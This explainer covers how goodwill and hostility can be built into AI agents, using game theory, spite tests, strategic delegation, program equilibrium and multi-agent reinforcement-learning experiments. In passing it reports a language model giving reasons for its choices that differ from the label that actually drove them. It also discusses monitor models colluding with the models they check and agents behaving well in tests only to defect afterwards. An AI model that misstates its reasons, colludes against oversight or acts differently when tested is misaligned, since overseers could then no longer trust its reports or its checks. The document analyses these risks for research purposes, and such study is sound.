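# Whether cooperation and hostility between AI agents can be built in, and what multi-agent training shows

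## What it means for one AI agent to help or frustrate another

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Examples include a program that trades shares, a self-driving car, and a language model that uses a web browser to complete a task. When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's choices affect how well the others do, and an agent can help the others, ignore them or work against them. Researchers study these situations using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and machine learning, in which they train agents together and observe how the agents come to treat one another.

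In early 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Such groups have quickly become more common, and agents now work in shared codebases and markets. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic thinks it is plausible that interactions between agents will outnumber those that involve a person. Dozens of copies of its model Claude worked together on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

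A developer might want to decide in advance how an agent will treat other agents, by building it to value their success or to count their losses as its own gains. It helps to define these dispositions before asking whether building them in works.

### Agents that learn

Many of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into an action. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment. This is harder than training one agent alone because each agent's surroundings include the other agents, which keep changing as they learn.

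Developers instead make a language-model agent by training a large language model on text, then training it to follow instructions, and then giving it tools and a task that takes many steps. The agent usually receives no reward during the task. Its behavior depends on its earlier training and on the text in its context, including any messages from other agents. So a designer can often write an attitude into a reinforcement learner as a term in the reward, but an observer has to infer a language-model agent's attitude from what it does.

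### A number for goodwill and hostility

The simplest way to describe an attitude is as a weight on someone else's payoff. Suppose an agent ranks outcomes by

own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff.

If *a* is zero, the agent is indifferent to the other. A positive *a* is goodwill, and a negative *a* is hostility. *How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (2017) uses this formula with a separate weight for each neighbour, so one player can be altruistic towards a second, spiteful towards a third and neutral towards a fourth. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) also allows both signs, and says most earlier work allowed only positive weights. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) uses the economists' "degree of spite", which it takes from a 2003 paper by Morgan and Steiglitz. This is *a* with the sign reversed, because it is the fraction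 of the other's payoff that is subtracted from the agent's own.

The formula adds two agents' payoffs together, so both must be measured in the same unit. If one agent counts in dollars and the other in cents, the same attitude gives a different *a* than if both counted in dollars.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the weight. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. An indifferent player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 beats 3, and 1 beats 0), so two indifferent players get 1 each when they could have had 3. A situation in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

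With the weight included, cooperating against a defector is worth 0 + 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so cooperating is better when *a* exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* and defecting is worth 5, since the other agent then gets nothing, so cooperating is better only when *a* exceeds 2/3.

| Own move, other's move | Payoffs (own, other's) | Value at *a* = −1 | Value at *a* = 0 | Value at *a* = 1/2 | Value at *a* = 1 |
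|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

An agent needs less goodwill to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. At *a* = 1/2, it cooperates with a defector, because doing so lowers its own payoff by only 1 and raises the other's by 4. It defects against a cooperator, because cooperating would lower its own payoff by 2 and raise the other's by only 3. When two such agents play each other, the stable outcomes are those where one defects and the other cooperates. Moderate goodwill can therefore leave an agent open to exploitation without securing mutual cooperation, the best joint result.

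*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) turns this into a general measure, the smallest weight on all players' total payoff that makes the best joint outcome stable. For the numbers above, that weight is 2. Because the total includes the agent's own payoff, this is the same threshold as *a* = 2/3 after rescaling.

A negative *a* doesn't change the agent's choice, because an indifferent agent already defects and hostility only gives it more reason to. It does weaken the agent's preference for mutual cooperation over mutual defection. At *a* = −1, the agent cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, so 3 each is worth no more to it than 1 each. If both agents have *a* = −1, whatever one gains the other loses, so the game is zero-sum and cooperation can't benefit both.

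### Telling an attitude from an act

We cannot tell from a single defection in the prisoner's dilemma whether an agent is hostile or indifferent. More generally, one act is weak evidence of an attitude, which is a lasting tendency to raise or lower another agent's payoff. If one warehouse robot blocks another's path, it may put a negative weight on the second robot's success. It may instead be indifferent to the second robot and block it as a punishment, to deter it from taking the wrong parcels again. Or it may have mistaken a harmless manoeuvre for an attempt to push in.

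By the definition Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, only the first robot is spiteful. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes agents that harm everyone, harm only members of a certain group, or take revenge for its own sake, but not agents that punish because punishment works. The definition biologists use, which goes back to W. D. Hamilton, is narrower in another way because it requires a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more.

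Hamilton's version suggests testing whether an agent will give up some of its own payoff to harm another when it can gain nothing by it. If the agent must give up *c* to reduce the other's payoff by *h*, then under the formula it should do so only when −*a* is greater than *c*/*h*. An agent that gives up 1 to make another lose 10 must have a weight below −1/10, provided the formula describes it at all. Raising *c* until the agent stops gives an estimate of how hostile it is.

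The hard part of testing an agent for spite is making sure it has nothing to gain from harming another. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes a suitable case in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, where a player occasionally gets the chance to remove 100 points from its opponent's score without losing any points itself and without the opponent being able to notice. Because the opponent cannot detect the harm, deterrence cannot explain it. An indifferent agent might still do it if it loses nothing, so deducting a few points from the agent for doing so makes the test sharper. Giving the agent correct information about what its opponent did, and why, should stop harm that rests on a mistake. Running the test once with an opponent that has behaved well and once with one that has just defected would separate general spite from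 revenge.

Even then, a positive result could reflect a habit. An agent trained where punishing others benefited it may keep punishing where it doesn't, and Macé and colleagues suspect that some human vengefulness is deterrence misapplied in this way. Psychologists who study animals test for habit by increasing an action's downsides or reducing its reward. If the action persists after it stops benefiting the animal, it is a habit rather than a purposeful action.

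Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, carried the method over to helpful reinforcement learners. Their simulated world holds a tall agent, which can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, and a short one, which can reach only shrubs and digests only yellow fruit. To help, the tall agent has to pick a yellow fruit and drop it for the other. The experimenters put a desert between the yellow fruit and the red, and made it wider and wider, so that helping took more and more time away from eating. They gave the tall agent a modified reward:

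own reward − β × (the amount by which its own recent reward exceeds the other's, or zero if it doesn't).

This goodwill is conditional, because the other agent's reward counts only while the tall agent is ahead. The experiment used three tall agents, with β at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, trained on deserts up to 15 cells wide and tested on deserts up to 20. As the cost of helping rose, the agent with the highest β kept helping the most. The agent with the lowest β stopped helping once there was any cost.

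That looks like evidence of a motive, but Mao and colleagues don't conclude that it is. An agent that keeps helping however much it loses by doing so may simply be inflexible. To rule that out, they would have to show that the agent does respond to losses when its behaviour has nothing to do with helping, and they had not run that comparison. A test for spite would need the same control.

The reasons a language model gives for helping or refusing another agent may not be its real ones. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five models treat other models. In one procurement task, they varied what Claude Opus 4.8 was told about its peer. A peer running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but labelled as Claude received resources 51% of the time, while a peer running on Claude but labelled as GPT-5.5 received them 15% of the time. The label drove the difference,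 but Claude seldom mentioned it. When it shared with a peer labelled as Claude, it usually said it was maximising efficiency; when it refused a peer labelled as something else, it usually said it had to focus on its own task.

Their trade-off test was more informative. They put Claude in the role of a monitor that could step in when one agent abused another, and told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it did. In the three conversations where this number made any difference, Claude always stepped in when it was below three, and did so less often as it rose towards 200. An agent that put a limited positive weight on the victim would behave this way, but so would an agent that had learned from human text when a decent person intervenes, which is why Cassel and colleagues speak only of "apparent" regard. The two kinds of agent would behave much the same in familiar circumstances.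 They may behave differently in circumstances unlike any in their training, where nobody yet has a reliable way to tell which kind an agent is.

### Ways to build an attitude in

The most direct way to make an agent help or frustrate others is through its reward. A designer adds a term for the other agents' payoffs, as in the fruit experiment, and training then favours policies that raise or lower those payoffs. The designer chooses the term's weight, but the trained agent may not act in line with it in every situation.

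A designer can also keep the reward the same and choose which games an agent trains on and which partners it plays with. In a zero-sum game, an agent does well only by hurting its opponent, so an agent trained only on such games could learn to treat hurting others as a proxy for doing well. Macé and colleagues propose replacing these games, where possible, with tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding harm. Partners matter because their behavior affects which actions earn more. Defecting earns 5 a round instead of 3 among agents that always cooperate, but among agents that retaliate it earns 5 once and then much less.

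Selection is easier to overlook. Developers often produce several candidates and keep the best, and the candidates' incentives depend on what "best" means. If it means the highest score, the others' scores are irrelevant. If it means the highest rank, a candidate can gain from a rival's loss, and Oesterheld points out that it would then benefit from giving up a little of its own score to greatly reduce a rival's. With only two candidates, the contest is zero-sum whatever game they are playing, and the effect generally weakens as the number of candidates grows. He proposes splitting the candidates into two groups, letting each candidate play only against the other group, and ranking it only within its own. This makes the contest less informative because each candidate meets fewer opponents. With 40 entrants, each would meet about 20 instead of 39.

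Developers can also shape language-model agents with instructions and character training. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the experimenters produced hostile agents by telling a model to win at all costs, or by hinting that it should consider eliminating its competitors, and gave the well-behaved agents a friendly prompt. They made other bad actors by further training on harmful advice and insecure code, with no instruction to be hostile. Developers also use training to give a model a general character. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, as Cassel and colleagues quote it, tells the model to keep the same core values with other AI systems that it has with people. An instruction is the easiest of these methods to use and probably the least durable, since whoever writes the next prompt can replace it. It has also been the usual method. As recently as August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why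 future AI agents will be trained to work together* described many multi-agent systems as elaborate prompting and expected joint training to take over.

Binding commitments change how agents act without changing their attitudes. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of a car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car might make room, but only if the first can commit to moving on rather than staying in the lane. Neither car needs any goodwill, but the second needs some way of knowing that the first will keep its commitment.

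### From Axelrod's tournaments to cooperative AI

Programs with built-in dispositions were competing against one another before modern machine learning. In *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported a tournament in which programs, mostly written by experts in game theory, played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Fourteen entries and one program that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds each. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit for tat won again, even though the entrants knew the results of the first.

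Tit for tat is a conditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates only with players that cooperate. It doesn't use payoffs, either its own or the other player's. The tournaments were thus an early demonstration that cooperative behaviour does not require goodwill if a rule makes it in the other player's interest to cooperate.

Tit for tat's success was real, but it depended on the scoring rule and the other entrants. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, pointed out that tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in any match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It came first on total points but would have come last on matches won. When they recalculated the first tournament as a two-stage contest, over every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time and another program won 30%. Knight, Campbell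 and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats, and a more elaborate relative of it, entered by Otto Borufsen, won 31%. They also found that the original field of entrants had been especially favourable to tit for tat.

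Most of the celebrated work on multiple AI agents had concerned games of pure conflict, such as chess, go and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues thought this a poor guide to the world. They distinguished pure common interest, pure conflict and the wide range of mixed motives in between, and argued that pure conflict is rare, because once a third player is present, two of the three will usually have some reason to cooperate. Yet in papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15% of citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, against 2% in economics. Dafoe and colleagues proposed a field of research called cooperative AI, to build agents that can understand one another, communicate, make commitments and set up institutions. They published a shorter version of the case in *Nature* in 2021. The Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and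 her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021) reports that they doubted cooperative intelligence would emerge as a by-product of other AI research.

This programme takes the agents' fundamental preferences as given and looks for ways to reach joint gains. It largely leaves the question of what those preferences should be to alignment research, which tries to make an AI system's goals match what people intend. Building goodwill or hostility into an agent falls between the two fields. Hammond and colleagues do list "cooperative dispositions" among the ways to reduce conflict, but warn that it may be unrealistic to assume that anyone can always adjust an agent's objectives.

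Their report also sorts what can go wrong between agents into three kinds of failure, and the weight *a* bears on each differently.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together despite having the same goal. In one experiment, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned the American convention of pulling to the right, and the other the Indian convention of pulling to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Making the models more willing to help would not have fixed the problem, because both already had the goal of letting the vehicle through.

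Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome between agents with partly different goals in which at least one agent could have done better without any doing worse. It includes wars and lawsuits, and also an overfished lake, or two players stuck at 1 point each in the prisoner's dilemma. The sign of *a* matters most in these cases, which are also where hostility built in by design would do its damage.

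Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, typically because it harms someone outside the group. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such programs can learn that high prices are profitable without any goodwill towards each other. Goodwill could still make collusion worse. Several AI safety proposals have one model check another's work, and they depend on the checker not siding with the model it checks.

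## When building in goodwill or hostility pays, according to game theory

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by sending an agent that cares about something else. Economists call this strategic delegation. Rivals who know the agent's goal adjust to how it will behave, and the owner can gain more from their adjustment than it loses because the agent isn't maximising profit. John Vickers analysed such games in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, applied the idea to the contracts that firms give their managers. In their model, the owners choose contracts at the same time, and then the managers compete, each knowing both contracts. The model works equally well if AI agents replace the managers and the weight *a* replaces the contract.

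### Two sellers who choose quantities

Suppose two sellers bring quantities *q*₁ and *q*₂ of the same good to market. They have no costs, and the price is 12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂. An agent that sells for the first owner and puts weight *a*₁ on the other seller's profit maximises

(*q*₁ + *a*₁*q*₂) × (12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂).

Setting the derivative with respect to *q*₁ to zero gives the agent's best quantity for any quantity the rival brings:

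*q*₁ = 6 − (1 + *a*₁)*q*₂/2.

If both agents are selfish (*a* = 0), the two equations give 4 units each. The price is 4 and each owner earns 16.

If the first agent has *a*₁ = −1, the term with *q*₂ disappears, so this agent brings 6 units whatever its rival does. A selfish rival then does best by bringing 3 units. The price falls to 3, and the hostile agent's owner earns 18 while the other owner earns 9.

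A selfish agent couldn't get the same result by announcing that it will bring 6. If the rival believed it and brought 3, the selfish agent would do better to bring 4.5 and earn 20.25, and the rival can work that out in advance. The hostile agent isn't tempted to bring less, because it really does count the rival's loss as a gain. This makes it spiteful by the definition Macé and colleagues use, even though its owner only wants profit.

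| Weights | Quantities | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| −1 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| −1 and −1 | 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| −1/3 and −1/3 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 and 13.5 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 6 | 0 and 36 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |

The other owner can build in hostility too, and if both choose −1, neither earns anything. To find where they might settle, take the first owner's side. Choosing a weight amounts to choosing *q*₁, knowing that the rival will answer with 6 − (1 + *a*₂)*q*₁/2. Putting that answer into the first owner's profit gives

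*q*₁ × (6 − (1 − *a*₂)*q*₁/2),

which is largest at *q*₁ = 6/(1 − *a*₂). If both weights equal *a*, each agent must therefore bring 6/(1 − *a*). But two agents with equal weights bring 12/(3 + *a*) each, from the equation for the best quantity. The two expressions agree only when *a* = −1/3. Each agent then brings 4.5 units and each owner earns 13.5. Neither owner wants to change: against a rival at −1/3, a selfish agent would earn 12.96 and an agent at −1 would earn 12.

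This is the only stable pair with equal weights, but there are others with unequal weights. An owner who faces an agent at −1 can do no better than send a selfish agent, so −1 and 0 is also stable, with profits of 18 and 9. In all these stable pairs, the total quantity is 9 and the total profit is 27, compared with a total profit of 32 for two selfish agents. Hostility can therefore raise one owner's profit, but it lowers the owners' combined profit. Buyers gain because the price falls from 4 to 3.

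Fershtman and Judd's contracts reward managers for a mixture of profit and sales and don't depend on the rival's profit, so their numbers differ, but the logic is the same. Both owners reward sales, so both managers sell more aggressively. When the firms have equal costs, Fershtman and Judd's formulas imply that each firm earns 72% of the profit it would have earned if both managers had maximised profit. The effect requires a small number of competitors. An owner with no competitors has nobody to influence, and as the number of firms grows, the best contract approaches one that rewards only profit.

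Fershtman and Judd's argument also depends on the manager having some discretion. If demand were known in advance, an owner could order the manager to produce a fixed quantity, which the other owner could not influence. It would also be stable for both owners to order the ordinary quantities, and both firms would usually be better off. They reply that owners don't know demand when they write the contract, and want a manager who can respond to it. People use AI agents rather than fixed instructions for much the same reason.

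Users as well as developers can distort an agent's goal. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) cites a finding that people who bid in auctions through learning agents can gain by lying to their own agent about how much the item is worth to them.

### Why goodwill pays when sellers set prices

Change one thing about the market, and the sign of the best weight flips. Suppose the sellers offer slightly different goods and choose prices, and that the first sells 12 − 2*p*₁ + *p*₂ units. It loses customers when it raises its own price and gains them when its rival does. An agent with weight *a*₁ then sets

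*p*₁ = 3 + (1 + *a*₁)*p*₂/4.

Two selfish agents each charge 4, sell 8 units and earn 32. An agent that gives its rival's profit a weight of −1 always charges 3. A selfish rival responds by cutting its own price to 3.75, and the hostile agent's owner earns 29.25, less than the 32 a selfish agent would have earned.

Here, a seller that charges more makes its rival charge more too, whereas in the quantity market a seller that brought more made its rival bring less. Each owner wants its rival to charge a lot. The same steps as before give a best price of 30/(7 − *a*₂) for the first owner, while two agents with equal weights charge 12/(3 − *a*). These prices are equal at *a* = +1/3, where both sellers charge 4.5 and earn 33.75.

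Economists call actions strategic substitutes when more of one player's action makes the other do less, and strategic complements when it makes the other do more. Quantities in the first market are substitutes, and prices in the second are complements. Fershtman and Judd find the same reversal with their contracts. When firms compete on price, owners pay managers to hold sales back, and prices move towards the level a monopolist would charge. Built-in goodwill between sellers benefits them at their customers' expense. One of Fershtman and Judd's reasons for leaving the rival's profit out of the contracts was legal, since paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit could count as a device for collusion.

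The amount of goodwill matters too. Against a selfish agent, an agent at +1 charges so much that its owner earns about 30.9, less than the 32 the owner would earn with a selfish agent. An agent at +1/3 earns its owner about 32.1, though its selfish rival earns more, about 33.5.

Whether goodwill or hostility pays also depends on who chooses the agents' weights. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) studies groups whose members all put the same weight on others. Raising that weight can lower the group's total payoff, but only at unstable equilibria. A single developer who supplied both sellers and wanted to maximize their total earnings would therefore build in goodwill even in the quantity market, where two agents with a weight of +1 earn 18 each. Two competing developers could end up with agents with a weight of −1/3 in the same market.

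### Selection can do the choosing

A population can arrive at a weight without anyone working it out, if agents with different attitudes play many games and those that earn more leave more copies. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because selection acts on what agents care about rather than directly on what they do. A developer who tries many variants and keeps the highest earners would be selecting attitudes in this way.

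In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a 1994 working paper published as an article in 1998, Bester and Güth compared altruistic and selfish agents and found that the winner depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. In 2000, Bolle and Possajennikov separately extended the approach to spite. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, altruism can be stable where raising one's action helps the other player, and spite where it hurts them. The two markets above fit this pattern, since raising one's price helps the rival and raising one's quantity hurts it. If sellers from one large population meet in random pairs, +1/3 is stable in the price market and −1/3 in the quantity market, because each is the only best reply to itself.

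All these results assume that agents can see each other's attitudes, and the advantage disappears if they can't. Suppose the agent at −1 enters the quantity market and its rival, taking it for a selfish agent, brings the usual 4 units. The hostile agent still brings 6, so the price is 2 and its owner earns 12, instead of the 16 a selfish agent would have earned. A hidden weight can never raise the owner's profit in a single game, because the rival's action is then fixed and a selfish agent, by definition, chooses the most profitable response to it.

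Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, proved that when agents can't observe one another's preferences, selfish preferences are stable in essentially any standard setting, provided the population divides into many groups that play separately.

Partial visibility is a harder case, and probably closer to the position of AI agents. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, suppose a few agents in a population of defectors would cooperate if they recognised each other. Such an agent gains 2 by cooperating with one of its own kind, since it gets 3 instead of 1, and loses 1 by cooperating with a defector. If *r* is the probability that its partner is of its own kind, cooperating raises its expected payoff when 2*r* is greater than 1 − *r*, which means *r* must be above 1/3.

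Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that a stable outcome can break down even if agents only rarely see each other's preferences. The example suggests why. On the rare occasions when these agents recognise each other for certain, *r* is 1 and they gain. The rest of the time they defect like everyone else and lose nothing. But Pardo (2017) found in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that if the signal carries almost no information about an agent's partner, ordinary strict equilibria (those in which any change of action makes a player worse off) stay stable, however often the signal arrives. For a rare kind of agent, such a weak signal leaves *r* close to zero.

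*r* can also be high because similar agents meet more often than they would by chance. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) studied this case when agents can't see each other's preferences. They found that the stable preference combines selfishness with a kind of morality in which an agent does what would be best if everybody did the same. The moral part grows as similar agents meet more often. This preference isn't a weight on the other agent's payoff, so the formula from the previous section can't express it. It does seem relevant to copies of one model working together, where an agent's partner is very likely to reason as it does.

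*Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) finds that when agents can choose their partners, neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the most efficient joint outcome are certain to prevail.

### Selection by relative success rewards hidden hostility

The hidden hostile agent, at −1, earned its owner 12. A selfish agent in its place would have earned 16, but the hostile agent still earned more than its selfish rival, which got only 8. If selection depends on which agent earns more than its rival, it favors hostility even when no one can see it.

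Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, worked out how much hostility this favours. Consider a population of *N* agents that all meet in pairs. All but one play *s*, and a newcomer plays *t*. The newcomer faces *s* in every match. Each of the others meets the newcomer in one of its *N* − 1 matches and faces *s* in the rest. The newcomer's lead over them is therefore largest when *t* maximises

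(newcomer's payoff against *s*) − (payoff of *s* against the newcomer)/(*N* − 1).

This is the formula for an attitude with *a* = −1/(*N* − 1). The weight is −1 for two agents, −1/3 for four, and −1/100 for 101. Selection keeps the actions that an agent with this weight would choose, whether or not any agent has that attitude.

A large population therefore safeguards against hostility in pairwise games, but not when a single act harms all rivals at once. If all *N* sellers trade in one market at one price, whoever sells the most earns the most as long as the price is above zero. Selection by relative profit then pushes total output up until the price reaches zero, whether there are two sellers or two hundred. With many sellers, each puts only a small negative weight on each rival's profit, but its extra output harms all of them. Oesterheld's point that rivalry between candidates generally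 weakens as their number grows therefore needs an exception for such contests.

The same argument undercuts the old claim that we can assume firms maximise profit because those that don't will go out of business. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can lower its own chance of survival and still be more likely to survive than its competitors, if it harms them more than itself.

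Spite can also evolve in a large population. In the standard model of evolution, a strategy spreads if it earns more than the whole population's average, and spite dies out. *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) showed that spite could evolve when selection depended on local outcomes instead. If the winner of each match survives and the loser doesn't, each match is in effect a population of two, however many agents there are in total.

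Selecting agents by their rank within a market can remove goodwill even where goodwill raises an agent's profit. In the price market, the agent at +1/3 earned more than a selfish agent would have in its place, but less than its selfish rival (32.1 to 33.5). The agent at −1 earned less than a selfish agent would have, but more than its rival (29.25 to 28.1). A developer who ranked the two agents by profit across separate markets would keep the one at +1/3, while a developer who kept the winner of each market would keep the one at −1.

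### Agents that can read each other's code

So far, cooperation has depended on what agents care about, but two completely selfish owners can also get it if their agents can read each other's programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game in which each player submits a program that can compare its own text with the other program's before choosing a move. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposes a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise.

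If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that defects, and gets at most 1. So neither has a reason to change, even though they play only once and neither cares about the other's payoff. The idea of matching source code goes back to work by McAfee and Howard in the 1980s.

Tennenholtz went on to prove that such programs can sustain a very wide range of results in any game with finitely many players and actions. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold that player to, whatever the player does. Any combination of strategies that gives every player at least this minimum is the result of some program equilibrium, because the programs can be written to punish whoever submits a different text. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the minimum is 1, readable code can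 therefore enforce mutual cooperation. It can also enforce a deal close to extortion, in which one player always cooperates and gets an average of 1, while the other cooperates a third of the time and gets about 4.33.

Comparing texts is also brittle, because adding a space to one of the programs makes two would-be cooperators defect. Later researchers designed programs that rely on proofs instead. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, analyse one of these programs, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Since its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

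DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if both can search long enough for a proof. This looks circular, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, but it follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If that statement has a short enough proof, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove the statement, and both copies find that proof.

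The default move matters a great deal. Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one to defect. With the payoffs used here, it gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0.

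A program can also simulate its opponent instead of proving things about it. Two programs that simulate each other could go on forever, so one design cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise copies what the simulated opponent does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the range of outcomes that simulation can sustain, but shows that it can't sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

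In practice, reading code has been difficult even when the programs are small. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this task. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that the best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about the code of players in such games.

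But the agents themselves are now mostly neural networks, and what a network will do can't be read from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Two copies of a model could in principle still confirm that they are copies with the same instructions, because comparing two files doesn't require understanding them. Agents from different developers usually couldn't do even that. As Duclaux and colleagues put it, an agent may know little more about another than which company or model family it comes from.

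Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that get only partial information about their opponents. Their main theorem on this question applies when each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. The only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which for the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent before dealing with it helps only if the agent can't tell the test from a real interaction, because otherwise it can behave well in the test and defect afterwards. In the researchers' experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other. The researchers regard that as a danger in some settings, because the same transparency could help AI systems collude when people are relying on them to check each other.

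### What the models leave out

In these models, an agent has exactly the weight its owner chose and acts on it perfectly. Simple learning agents can come close to this in simple markets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a simulation in which two selfish learning agents chose quantities in a market much like the one above. Averaged over 20 runs, they settled at 2.95 units, where the theory predicts 3. That market had only ten possible quantities and unchanging demand, so the result is weak evidence of how large networks would act in unfamiliar situations.

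Each model also sets the weight for a single game. An agent sold as a general assistant will face quantity markets, price markets and many situations that resemble neither, and no single weight suits them all. Two owners who used the quantity market's weight of −1/3 in the price market would each earn 30.24 instead of 32. The worst outcome in either market is also only zero profit. In conflicts where the two sides can destroy what they are competing for, hostility that looks profitable in these models could lead to large losses.

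Delegation works as a commitment only if the owner can't quietly reverse it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews behavioural experiments in which people delegated to artificial agents, and concludes that delegating did work as a commitment because it kept them from changing course mid-game. Between games, though, an owner can change the prompt or retrain the model. A built-in attitude also may not be the best thing to commit to. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* leaves the agents' payoffs unchanged and instead lets firms choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn.

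Finally, owners would stay at an equilibrium if they reached it, but they may never reach it. Suppose two developers start with selfish agents in the quantity market and retrain at the same time, each choosing the best weight against the other's last version. Against a selfish rival the best weight is −1, so both switch to −1 and earn nothing. Against a rival at −1 the best weight is 0, so both switch back. Each developer's earnings would keep alternating between 16 and 0, and the weights would never reach the equilibrium of −1/3. If they took turns instead, the first to retrain would choose −1, and the other would do best to leave its own agent selfish and earn 9.

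## Experiments that write the attitude into the reward

Training may not give an agent exactly the attitude its designer wrote into the reward. Researchers have studied what training does produce by adding a term for other agents' payoffs to the reward, training the agents, and comparing them with selfish ones. Most of these experiments use small video games.

### Rivals and partners in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) gave each paddle its own neural network, whose only input was the screen image. A player that missed the ball always received a reward of −1. The player that scored received a reward of ρ, which the researchers varied from +1 to −1.

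We can read ρ as the weight *a* with its sign reversed. Suppose a player gets a reward of −1 for missing and no direct reward for scoring. A player with weight *a* then gets −*a* when the other misses, so ρ = −*a*. Ordinary Pong, where ρ is +1, is a match between two agents with *a* = −1.

| ρ | Weight *a* | Hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
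| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | +0.75 | 409.5 | 592 |
| −1 | +1 | 654.7 | 393 |

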